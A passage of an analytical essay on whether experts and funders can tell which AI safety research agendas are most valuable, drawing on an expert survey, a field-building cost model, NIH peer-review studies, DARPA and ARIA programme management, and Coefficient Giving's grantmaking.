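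Sempere treats the convergence as weak evidence of accuracy and suggests having a separate group value the same grants independently. For important decisions, he recommends working through the steps by which a project is supposed to help. In a quick example about GovAI, the Oxford group, he supposes a 12 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30 per cent chance that it is then built in Britain, and a 90 per cent chance that DeepMind builds it. He supposes that GovAI's work would then raise the chance that things go well from 50 to 55 per cent.

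Multiplying the three probabilities by the gain of 5 percentage points gives a reduction in risk of about 0.16 points. Sempere reports 0.08, apparently because he also multiplied by the initial 50 per cent. When he replaced the single numbers with ranges, he reported 0.52, but the ranges he printed give an average of only about 0.05. Because the calculation is explicit, a reader can at least find such slips and see which number matters most. That number is the gain of 5 points, and Sempere says a better estimate could be anywhere from under 0.5 to over 5. A commenter objected that the calculation leaves out GovAI's main contribution, which is bringing people into the field.

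### The 2025 survey of specialists

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compared lines of research more directly. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew about. Fifty-three did so, between December 2024 and March 2025. For each area, they said how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

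- Importance: solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million of extra investment over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers to each question and multiplied the two averages to give each area a "promise" score out of 25. They left out 29 areas with fewer than three ratings on either question. The table shows the top four of the remaining 76, the bottom three, and some others relevant to the arguments in earlier sections.

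| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
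| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 |
| 15 | Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 |
| 39 | Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 |
| 59 | Embedded agency, a part of agent foundations | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis, a part of interpretability | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 |
| 74 | Double descent and overparameterisation | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
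| 75 | Implicit bias of optimisation algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| 76 | Optimisation and loss landscapes | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

Areas that test or monitor AI systems scored highest, and general theory about why neural networks learn scored lowest. The wording of the questions probably contributed to this, because researchers can build a useful test in two years with $10 million, but few people would expect a theory of agency with the same time and money. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions count against slow or expensive work, including some security work. Protecting access to AI systems, for example, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Someone who agrees with Soares could accept every rating in the table and still choose a theoretical programme, because the survey asked about progress within two years and counted a disaster that kills 101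 people as severe harm.

The two interpretability areas are 47 places apart. Feature and circuit analysis, which probably covers most work on sparse autoencoders, came near the bottom. The survey closed shortly before DeepMind's team published disappointing results on sparse autoencoders, so the respondents' preference for testing and applying methods looks well judged in hindsight, although only about seven people rated each area. A year or two earlier, the seventeen experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* had been most excited about mechanistic interpretability (working out how a network's parts produce its behaviour), governance research, and evaluations that look only at a model's inputs and outputs. Evaluations did well with both groups, but the interviewees were different people answering a different question, so the contrast on interpretability doesn't show that anyone changed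 their mind.

Most of the exact ranks mean very little. Only three people rated the top area's importance, and all gave it 5. If one of them had answered 3 instead, the area would have come sixth. If four people rate an area and their answers have a standard deviation of 1 and both averages are 4, the promise score has a standard error of about 2.8, while the gap between first and fifteenth place is only 4.25.

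Different people also rated different areas. The survey encouraged respondents to rate the areas they had expertise in, often the ones they had chosen to work on. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check how far they favoured their own work. If specialists in evaluations mark more generously than theorists, evaluations will rank higher even if the two kinds of work are equally valuable. All four of the survey's accountability areas received too few ratings to be ranked, although Critch gave accountability one of his two highest scores for helpfulness.

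### Why a five-point scale hides large differences

The top area's promise score is about 4.6 times the bottom area's. The largest ratio the scoring allows is 25, between an area with two perfect scores and one with two scores of 1, so no set of answers could have shown a hundredfold difference. The scores therefore don't establish that safety research differs in value by at most a factor of about five, a figure close to Tomasik's guess about charities in one field.

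For the importance question, respondents rated how strongly they agreed that solving an area would "significantly" reduce a risk. A respondent could reasonably give a 5 ("strongly agree") both to an area that would reduce the risk by a tenth and to one that would reduce it by nine tenths. The scale measures how sure people are that an effect passes some threshold, so it doesn't show how much larger one effect is than another.

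Nobody knows how much value a point on the scale represents either. The top area's two averages add up to 9.25 points and the bottom area's to about 4.33, a gap of about 4.9. The table shows how much more valuable the top area would be if each extra point, on either question, multiplied value by a fixed amount.

| Value of one extra point | Top area compared with bottom |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | about 7 times |
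| 2 times as much | about 30 times |
| 3 times as much | about 220 times |
| 10 times as much | about 83,000 times |

The same survey answers are compatible with every row, so they don't distinguish a respondent who thinks σ is 0.5 from one who thinks it is 2. That would require asking people directly how many times as valuable one area is as another. Sempere did this, and his participants' answers were often inconsistent.

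### The ratios in a model of field-building

Some people have had to choose explicit ratios for their calculations. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, published in 2023, uses a model built for the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building organisation. The model measures the benefit of courses, student groups and stipends in "quality-adjusted research years". One unit is a year of work by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Research on adversarial robustness aims to stop people from fooling AI systems with specially designed inputs.

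The model multiplies this unit by factors for a person's role, ability and topic. A professor counts as 10 scientists and an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. The model treats research on trojans, hidden flaws that make an AI system misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger, as 10 times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness. Some other research counts as zero. For a hypothetical prize competition, the modellers assigned a relevance of 100 to research on making AI systems averse to power.

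These multipliers largely determine the results. In one of the model's examples, a $500,000 grant pays an unusually able scientist to work on trojans for a year. The scientist's ability and the topic each contribute a factor of 10, which makes 100 units. Adjustments such as the one for time reduce this to 84, or about 170 units per million dollars. If the same scientist worked on adversarial robustness instead, the grant would produce about 8.4 units. The tenfold difference between the topics is an input to the model, so citing the result as evidence for it would be circular.

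The modellers call their numbers "first-pass guesses" and say that most were made after only a short moment of thought, then adjusted for consistency and differences of opinion. The ratios therefore reflect what specialists found reasonable to assume, including tenfold and hundredfold gaps between topics within technical safety research.

The survey includes a very similar pair of areas. Defending against poisoned training data and backdoors (another name for trojans) scored 14.06 for promise, while robustness to adversarial inputs scored 9.75. Backdoors come out ahead by a factor of 1.4 in the survey and 10 in the model. For the two to agree, each point on the survey's scales would have to multiply value by about 6.3, which would make the survey's top area about 8,600 times as valuable as its bottom one. That figure is not credible, because most of these averages rest on only three or four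 ratings. But the calculation shows how much the apparent spread depends on the value assigned to each point, which the survey's respondents never considered.

### Large differences and agreement are separate questions

Experts can agree that some research programmes are vastly more valuable than others but disagree about which ones. If each expert has a different favourite, a newcomer who trusts them all equally has no reason to prefer any programme, just as she had none when she thought Soares and the empirical researchers were equally likely to be right. She would have a clear favourite if the experts all thought the same programme was worth 1.5 times as much as the others, but she would lose little by choosing another.

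O'Brien and colleagues measured agreement by the variance of the ratings, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer and about 4 when half the respondents answer 1 and half answer 5. The variance was lowest, at 0.29, among the sixteen people who rated work on detecting abilities that a model hides or that nobody has yet measured. The five areas with the strongest agreement are all among the fifteen most promising, and four of them involve evaluation, monitoring, detection or validation.

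High average scores tend to come with agreement, partly because of arithmetic. If four people rate an area and the average is 4.75, three of them must have answered 5 and the other 4. An average near the middle of the scale is compatible with strong disagreement. Feature and circuit analysis averaged 3.43 for importance with a variance of 2.95, which answers of 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1 would produce. If those were the answers, most of the experts thought the area important and a minority strongly rejected it, so its low rank would not mean that they thought it mediocre.

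Experts disagreed most about building AI systems that people can verify to be safe, with a combined variance of 2.80 among about twelve people. With this much disagreement, the average is a poor guide. Someone considering the area would learn more by asking one enthusiast and one critic what each expects to happen, since the dispute may depend on something she can form her own view about, such as how soon dangerous systems will arrive.

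Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. That is strong agreement that some safety research is worth funding, but it doesn't show whether one area is far better than another.

Where these exercises allow a comparison, experts agreed more about the order of the options than about the ratios between them. Sempere's six researchers ranked the documents similarly but disagreed enormously about their relative value, and backdoors ranked ahead of adversarial robustness in both the survey and the field-building model. The order is enough for the engineer if two jobs suit her equally well, but she needs the ratio if she would be three times as productive in the area that experts rank lower. Because the experts' ratios are noisy, and noise exaggerates differences, she should assume the real gap is smaller than the one they report.

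## How well public science funders and their programme managers pick winners

Nobody can yet check experts' ratings of AI safety programmes against results, because most of the results are still to come. But the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has scored medical research proposals for decades, and anyone with the data can compare those scores with what the funded projects produced.

At NIH, a panel of scientists scores each proposal. The agency turns the average score into a percentile, where 0 is best and 100 is worst, and its institutes generally fund proposals in that order until their money runs out.

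### Do good scores predict good research?

The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) tracked the papers, citations and patents that followed from 137,215 of the NIH's main project grants, awarded between 1980 and 2008. Grants scored one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) led to about 15 per cent fewer citations. That figure adjusts for field, year and the applicant's publications, experience, earlier grants and institution, so the panels apparently saw something in the proposals that was not on the applicants' CVs. The same difference in score was also associated with 14 per cent fewer patents and 22 per cent fewer papers that ranked in the most-cited 0.1 per cent for their year.

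The grants also varied widely in the citations they produced. The median grant led to 116 citations, while the mean was 291 and the standard deviation 574. A lognormal distribution with σ of about 1.3 roughly fits these figures, and it would give a grant at the 90th percentile about 28 times as many citations as one at the 10th. Part of this spread comes from comparing old grants with new ones and large fields with small ones. The spread is also in realised value, and the scores predicted very little of it.

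*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that group, scores explained about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. If NIH funded only the better-scored half of these grants, a grant in the more-cited half would have a 58 per cent chance of being funded, compared with 50 per cent in a lottery. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile of 0, 17 per cent led to no citations.

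### How both findings can be true

The two papers mostly describe the same weak relationship in different ways. In the sample that Fang and colleagues used, each extra percentile point went with about 10 fewer citations. Scores had a standard deviation of nearly 6 points, which corresponds to about 54 citations, while citations had a standard deviation of about 600. The correlation is the ratio of these two citation figures, about 0.09, and its square gives the share of variation explained, a little under 1 per cent. Li and Agha measured how much the average outcome changes with the score. That change is real but small compared with the differences between grants with the same score.

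Both papers also cover only grants that NIH funded, so neither tests how well panels reject bad proposals. Reviewers may be good at separating poor proposals from good ones even if they cannot rank the good ones. They do seem to recognise a few outstanding proposals. Grants with a percentile of 2 or better received significantly more citations than the rest, but between 3 and 20 the percentile was only weakly related to citations. Li and Agha also found the strongest relationship at the very top.

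*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) describes mock NIH panels in which 43 scientists scored 25 real applications. The study found no agreement among the reviewers, and an application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that each reviewer was fairly consistent, but different reviewers gave very different scores to applications in which they had found the same number of weaknesses.

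Discussion made the panels look more reliable than they were. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, agreement was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them, so a different panel would have reached a different consensus. This is a good reason to distrust the agreement among Sempere's six participants after their hour of discussion.

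But NIH had already funded all 25 applications in the experiment, so they were all good. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) show in *When zero may not be zero* that reviewers' scores correlate less when proposals are similar in quality. If the true quality of proposals varies as much as reviewers' errors do, two reviewers' scores will have a correlation of 0.5 across all proposals. Among the best fifth, quality varies much less but the errors are just as large, so the correlation drops to about 0.18. With only two or three reviewers per proposal, a study can easily estimate it as zero. Erosheva and colleagues estimated reliabilities above 0.6 when they used data on the whole range of applications to NIH and another funder.

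Some often-quoted evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81 to 82 per cent of poorer applications but only 33 to 35 per cent of top ones. Most of that gap could arise simply because reviewers reject more applications than they approve. If two reviewers each approved one application in five at random, the second would agree with 80 per cent of the first one's rejections but only 20 per cent of the approvals.

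Better reviewers might not help much either. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found moderate reliability, averaging between 0.50 and 0.65. Reviewers picked for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members did. Only about 3 per cent of the disagreement came from reviewers' stable habits, such as harshness, so replacing harsh reviewers would change little.

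### What a weak forecast is worth

In a heavy-tailed field, choosing proposals by review score is better than a lottery even if scores explain only 1 per cent of the variation. Suppose the value of proposals has a σ of 1.3 and its logarithm has a correlation of 0.1 with the scores. The top-scoring tenth of proposals would then be worth about 25 per cent more, on average, than a tenth drawn by lot. For a funder with a billion dollars to spend, that gain would easily cover the cost of the reviews. With perfect foresight, the chosen tenth would be worth about five times as much as a random tenth, so reviewers this inaccurate would capture only a small part of the possible gain.

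Fang and colleagues suggest a compromise in which reviewers identify the best 20 per cent of proposals and the agency then chooses among them by lottery or according to its own priorities. Reviewers no longer have to rank the top proposals against each other, which is where their effort achieves least, though the agency should probably still fund the few outstanding proposals directly.

The NIH results are only a rough guide for AI safety. Panels compare proposals on related topics, so the studies test whether experts can rank projects within a field. They don't test whether anyone could have predicted that one field would be worth more than another, which is closer to the choice between interpretability and agent foundations. Citations are also a poor measure of value in AI safety, where a widely cited technique can speed up the development of dangerous systems. And NIH reviewers can learn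 from decades of finished projects, while safety researchers have few. These differences suggest that experts pick winners no more accurately in AI safety than at NIH, though the studies can't be used to estimate how accurately they do so.

### The programme manager at DARPA

NIH staff occasionally overrule the panels. About 1 per cent of the grants in Li and Agha's data were funded despite a percentile worse than 50. Among these grants, worse scores went with more citations, which suggests that the staff who made these exceptions had noticed something the panels missed.

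DARPA, the US defence research agency, relies on its programme managers' judgement for nearly everything. One manager thinks of a programme, persuades the agency to fund it, chooses the teams and supervises them. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think the model suits research with a definite mission, on young technologies that could still improve a lot, in areas existing institutions serve badly. Much of AI safety arguably fits this description.

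A single manager can also take risks on projects that a panel would reject by averaging its reviewers' scores. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney compared the projects chosen by staff at ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version of DARPA, with those that peer review would have chosen. The staff tended to prefer proposals that divided the reviewers, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic.

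This preference makes sense if value is heavy-tailed. Suppose three reviewers score one proposal 5, 5 and 5 out of 10, and another 9, 4 and 2. Both average 5. But if each extra point doubles the value and each reviewer is equally likely to be right, the second proposal's expected value is about 5.5 times the first's.

In *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021), the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher describes the job of a DARPA programme manager. Between 2011 and 2014 she created HACMS, an $80 million programme on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that software does what its specification requires. Most people thought such methods worked only on toy problems. In 2017, professional hackers with access to one part of a Boeing helicopter's mission computer tried and failed to break into the rest of it during a flight.

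A new programme manager at DARPA has to answer a list of questions from George Heilmeier, who directed the agency in the 1970s. The questions include what the manager is trying to do, how people do it today, who would care if it worked, and what mid-term and final "exams" would show whether it is working. The last question is close to what an applicant to a sparse autoencoder team should have asked in 2023. The manager then has half an hour to present the idea to DARPA's leaders and another half hour to answer their questions. If they approve, she writes a call for proposals and picks the teams with advice from government experts. She then visits the teams, connects those that could help each other and looks for approaches no longer worth pursuing.

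Joshua Elliott, who managed DARPA programmes from 2017 to 2023, says in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* that a manager may ask the wrong question, start at the wrong time or misjudge what is technically possible. Over about four years, Elliott spent $10–12 million on hand-built software that extracted causal claims from text. When large language models arrived, he replaced all of it with a fine-tuned model, which on the first attempt worked as well and sometimes much better. He thinks the idea was sound when he pitched it, but he had not foreseen how quickly related technology would advance.

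He also took too long to learn that a programme has to work as a group of people as well as a technical plan. He took on too much, too, and describes managers trying to run eight programmes and fourteen technology handovers at once. DARPA traditionally hired managers for ambitious ideas, drive and the ability to communicate, and thought little about management experience, so someone who is excellent at picking research can still do the job badly.

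The evidence that programme managers pick well is much thinner than the evidence on peer review. People remember DARPA for the internet and GPS, but nobody has measured the results of its forgotten programmes as Li and Agha did for NIH's grants. Elliott says very few programmes fail completely, because even those that miss their goals usually advance their fields. That may be true, but it is weak evidence that managers pick well, because almost any research with a large budget advances something. Fisher was also describing her own success, in an article that encouraged others to apply for the job.

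### Stopping or redirecting work midway

A programme manager who picks a weak project can still do well by noticing early. *Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) examines how ARPA-E manages projects after funding them. Most public funders largely leave researchers alone after awarding a grant, but the paper describes how ARPA-E's staff can abandon a project, or cut or extend its budget or timeline. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* reports that a manager can quickly end a project that fails to progress. Being able to extend projects matters as much as being able to stop them, because the money from a failing project is useful only if a better one can use it.

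How much an agency gains from stopping weak projects early depends on what a manager can learn partway through. Suppose each project takes four years, one in ten succeeds, and the agency can pay for twenty project-years. It can fund five projects to completion and expect an average of 0.5 successes. Alternatively, it can start more projects, review each after a year and continue only those that pass.

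| Review after one year | Projects started | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.5 |
| Always right | about 15 | about 1.5 |
| Right 80% of the time | about 11 | about 0.9 |
| No better than a coin toss | 8 | 0.4 |

A review that is right 80 per cent of the time nearly doubles the expected number of successes, although the manager was no better at choosing projects at the start. A useless review is worse than none, because it ends good projects as readily as bad ones. Stopping early is most valuable in research that produces informative results early, such as the comparison of sparse autoencoders with linear probes. A theory of agency might look equally unfinished after one year whether or not it would eventually succeed, so a manager who demanded early results would end most of the good projects.

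Managers also need a reason to stop projects. DARPA's managers serve at most six years, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a similar policy. ARIA (2026) argues that a fixed term forces programme directors to cut projects that are not working. But a short term could also make a manager impatient with slow research, and her successor may care less about finishing her projects.

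### AI Forge

The US government now applies this model to AI safety through AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre. The programme will fund university-led teams and give them access to computing power and models they usually lack. Its 2026 guide for applicants, *AI Forge*, sets fifteen challenges, five each in interpretability, control and adversarial robustness.

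In one of them, researchers have to work out why an AI agent failed after a long series of steps, without looking inside the model. In another, they have to develop secure "sandboxes" to contain an agent nobody can fully trust. The sandbox work resembles the AI control research described earlier, though DARPA uses "control" for any technique that makes systems reliably do what people intend.

The White House had already chosen the three areas in its 2025 AI Action Plan. Eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen military and intelligence bodies agreed on the challenges at a workshop in January 2026. A manager in AI Forge can therefore choose among teams and approaches, but could not act on a conviction that agent foundations is worth a hundred times as much as adversarial robustness.

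AI Forge also has a different purpose from most AI safety research. The specialists in O'Brien and colleagues' survey gave robustness to adversarial inputs a low score, but armies have enemies who will attack their systems, so DARPA can sensibly value it more. One challenge is to secure systems that keep learning from new data during a mission. DARPA holds that the military benefits of such systems outweigh the risks. Critch or Soares might well consider success on this challenge harmful, because it would help bring powerful systems into use sooner.

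DARPA plans to update the guide every six months. Elliott worked on text extraction for four years, long enough for eight updates, and one of them might have revealed the problem sooner. But an update mainly affects future proposals, and a project already under way will stop only if its manager decides to stop it.

### Safeguarded AI's changes of direction

The UK has gone further. ARIA, which Fisher now leads, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, which began in 2024 under David Dalrymple (davidad). The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use mathematical models of the world to check what other AI agents proposed to do. ARIA hoped to give AI the kind of numerical safety guarantees expected of nuclear power and passenger aircraft. One part of the programme would develop mathematical tools, another would train AI systems to use them, and a third would test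 the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

ARIA first dropped its plan to train specialised AI systems to use the programme's tools. Its *Safeguarded AI* funding page describes an £18 million award for a non-profit organisation to do this work, and the agency had offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to write full proposals. In November 2025, davidad explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI systems were improving faster than expected. ARIA decided that it would do more good by improving the tools instead.

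ARIA then cancelled the second round of funding for applications such as energy and supply chains and turned towards cybersecurity, while letting existing projects finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available. By the end of April 2026, davidad had become a technical adviser and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, had taken over as director.

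Ammann's revised thesis for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gave a further reason for the new direction. The original plan was meant to help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. Timely international agreement on this had become less likely, so the programme would instead help society withstand attacks and failures, starting with software that AI agents can prove secure. Ammann cites HACMS, Fisher's old programme, as evidence that this is possible in principle. The Safeguarded AI programme will end in 2027.

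Moving the £18 million, about 30 per cent of the budget, looks like a good decision because ARIA did it before paying for AI systems that ordinary commercial models might soon have overtaken. Elliott had discovered this problem only after spending the money. Both cases show an error that reviewers of individual proposals would probably have missed. Even if the teams were excellent and the proposals sound, the plans depended on how fast AI would improve, and it improved faster than the managers expected.

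The decision to keep the tools is harder to judge. They were originally meant to help persuade the world to use gatekeepers, and are now meant to make important software secure. Good tools may be useful for both purposes. But an organisation that already has staff, contracts and expertise also tends to find new reasons to continue, and nearly all the public explanations come from ARIA itself. A stronger test would be whether ARIA would start the same toolkit today if it had nothing invested in it.

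Safeguarded AI's first director, davidad, has since moved towards a different approach. In a July 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent, lower than before, and looks to moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, as part of a path to aligned AI. His change of mind is only weak evidence against formal verification, since Ammann knows the work just as well and has stayed with it. The teams building the tools kept their contracts, funding and objectives when Ammann took over, but davidad's change of mind would have mattered to a researcher who had joined mainly because she trusted his judgement.

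## The grantmaker who chooses among safety agendas

Private donors were funding AI safety research long before ARIA started Safeguarded AI. The biggest funder, by a wide margin according to *AI safety funder bulletin*, is Coefficient Giving, which entered the field in 2015 as Open Philanthropy and changed its name in November 2025. Sempere's participants tried to value its 2018 grants. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. A DARPA manager builds a programme around one idea, but a grantmaker on Coefficient's technical AI safety team can support interpretability, control and theory in the same month. If those agendas differ vastly in value and she can tell which are better, few people are in a better position to direct money to them.

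The team's grantmaking has grown quickly. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (Mendel, 2025), Jake Mendel, who had joined about a year earlier, reported that the team made $40 million of grants in 2024 and would make over $140 million in 2025, with only three grant investigators. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives slightly higher figures of $46 million and $157 million, the second covering more than 200 grants. These figures are for technical research. Including security and training for new people, Coefficient committed $351 million in 2025, and it expects the total for 2026 to exceed $1 billion (*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*).

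Nearly everyone who has described this job in public has a reason to make it sound good. Mendel was recruiting colleagues. Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, whose 2026 guide to grantmaking discloses that its author used to work at Coefficient. These people know the work far better than outsiders do, but recruitment posts leave out grantmakers who made no difference. They say a new grantmaker releases money that would otherwise sit idle, creates or enlarges projects, and chooses better ones. The evidence for each claim is different.

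### Money that would otherwise wait

According to Mendel, when someone turns this job down, it usually stays empty. When Coefficient offered him his job, it told him that it was no longer considering any other candidates. A year later the team wanted three or four more grantmakers, and he doubted that it would find enough. It looks for people who could succeed as researchers, but most of them would rather stay in research. Some strong researchers also lack other skills the job needs. Coefficient could lower its standards, but he thinks lowering them much would cause slow, diffuse harm. He admits that the team may have this trade-off wrong.

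Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, estimates in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026) that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. With one fewer grantmaker, he writes, that money usually sits in an account for another year. Another Coefficient Giving advertisement for the same hiring round gives a lower average of at least $10 million a year per grantmaker. That figure covers biosecurity as well as AI, and the advertisement adds that many people move over $50 million in their first year. Someone considering the job should probably not treat $30 million as typical.

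Muehlhauser's claim is also about delay, since money left unspent in 2026 can still be spent in 2027. A grantmaker who spends the money now adds only the difference between what it can achieve now and what it could achieve later. Coefficient Giving considers this difference large, because powerful AI may arrive within a few years and organisations need time to hire and plan. Someone who expects dangerous AI to be decades away should value spending the money sooner much less.

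One commenter on Muehlhauser's post found the claim hard to believe, saying he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million well. He had worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder whose recruits spend a month or two looking for groups that seem good and short of money, then give out millions of dollars. If that method works, he argued, Coefficient could copy it, and if it doesn't, the smaller fund should stop using it.

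Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap:

- It may be trying to depend less on Coefficient.
- It may be able to use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard.
- It may have become able to grow only recently, since its last grant.
- It may be waiting in a queue because nobody at Coefficient is free to look at it.

Only the last two are staff shortages, so hiring another grantmaker would do little about the first two. A lack of staff therefore explains only part of the unspent money, and nobody outside Coefficient can say how large that part is.

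The same discussion leaves it unclear who can fill the empty posts. Julian Hazell, who had recently been a grantmaker at Coefficient, had told the commenter that candidates needed perhaps six years of work experience. Muehlhauser did not fully agree, and named four people his team had hired straight from university or during or after graduate school. Another reader pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. If the standard is that high, "nobody else would have taken the job" may be true for a person who gets an offer, but most applicants have little reason to expect one.

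The shortage of grantmakers could get worse. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic staff and the foundation that owns part of OpenAI could together give away $37–100 billion a year, across all causes, once both companies go public. Hazell, who now works for another funder, told 80,000 Hours that the prospect of too few people to direct such money "keeps me up at night". The estimate depends on share prices and on donors keeping their promises, so it would be risky to base a career on it alone.

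Coefficient Giving has meanwhile found ways to give away more money without hiring in proportion. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and grants are much bigger. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. One grant of $160 million, to Geoffrey Irving's new alignment research organisation, Resolution, was larger than the technical team's total giving in 2025. Coefficient still says staff time is its main limit. But if large grants to well-known people take little staff time per dollar, the work still waiting for staff is probably on small or untested projects, where an additional grantmaker moves less money but her judgement matters more.

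### Projects that would not have existed

Mendel spends most of his time trying to get better grant proposals. He writes calls that describe the research his team wants, pitches agendas to promising researchers and urges applicants to plan something bigger. He thinks people wrongly picture a grantmaker with a pile of proposals, deciding which of the borderline ones to accept.

His main example began when Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 for the computing power for one experiment. Mendel encouraged him to aim higher, and after several conversations gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try to found something ambitious in formal software verification, the field in which Fisher had run HACMS. They started a company called Theorem, which won a place at the start-up investor Y Combinator and then raised money at one of the highest valuations in that year's intake. Both founders say they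 would have been very unlikely to set such large goals without the grant.

The founders' testimony is decent evidence that Mendel changed what they did, although they may overstate the help of someone who gave them $1 million. It is weaker evidence that he reduced risk from AI. A valuation measures what investors hope to earn, so it is evidence of success rather than impact, in Ngo's terms. Mendel describes his enthusiasm for formal verification as reasonable rather than strong.

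80,000 Hours collected similar cases. Hazell suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank behind the 2025 survey of specialists, start a fellowship teaching practical policy skills. His advice and a grant persuaded the institute to go ahead, but it had already considered the idea and might have done so later anyway. In another case, two researchers were leaving a major AI company and both had other job offers. Catherine Brewer, who works at Coefficient, thinks they would probably not have founded their organisation if their grant had come more slowly.

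Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, writes in his letter that many of Coefficient's best grants were far above its usual standard, but that there was nothing to fund until it had recruited a founder or helped build the organisation. If he is right, a grantmaker who only chose among applications would never see some of the most valuable projects.

Berger's best-known example is MATS, which began as a side project by students connected with Stanford. Coefficient gave the project $250,000 in 2019. Its first round had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several rounds a year with about 100 fellows in each, and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger says that many of the most important grantees did not look important at the start. That is a good argument for making small early grants to many people, but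 it counts against the idea that grantmakers could recognise the winners in advance. Berger also had no reason, in a chief executive's letter, to list the other small grants of 2019 that led nowhere.

Grantmakers who spend time creating organisations have less time to make other grants. Muehlhauser says creating organisations takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing grants or answering applications, and his team closed an open call for proposals to do more of it. In March 2026, Berger acknowledged that the same choice might keep Coefficient's AI giving from rising much that year. A new grantmaker therefore can't achieve the full value of both kinds of work. If she directs $100 million in a year, she is probably mostly expanding existing organisations.

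Sometimes a grant amounts to a bet on an agenda. Mendel and a colleague, Matt MacDermott, recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory best known for pioneering AI control. If control research makes disaster more likely, as one reader thought, a grant of that size does a great deal of damage. If control is among the best agendas, they may have done more for it than they could have in a lifetime of their own experiments.

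Another drawback of steering, 80,000 Hours warns, is that applicants may go to great lengths to follow a suggestion that the grantmaker did not feel strongly about. A researcher with a good idea can end up carrying out a grantmaker's mediocre one. Berger worries about this too, and doesn't want Coefficient to treat the people it funds like subcontractors.

### Choosing better projects

Mendel says his team roughly tripled both its staff and its grants in a year, and the team thinks the spread of impact per dollar stayed about the same. This would mean that Coefficient was far from running out of good projects. If the value of safety grants grew only with the square root of the money spent, tripling the money would have cut the impact per dollar by about 42 per cent.

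The claim is hard to check. Most of the grants were less than a year old when he wrote, so "impact" can only have meant what the team that chose them expected them to achieve. The extra staff also may not explain all the growth. According to Berger, the team decided in early 2025 that better AI models had made experimental safety research easier, and that the field now lacked money and people more than useful ideas. It issued a detailed call for proposals and simplified its approval process. Those changes might have raised the number of good grants even with fewer new staff.

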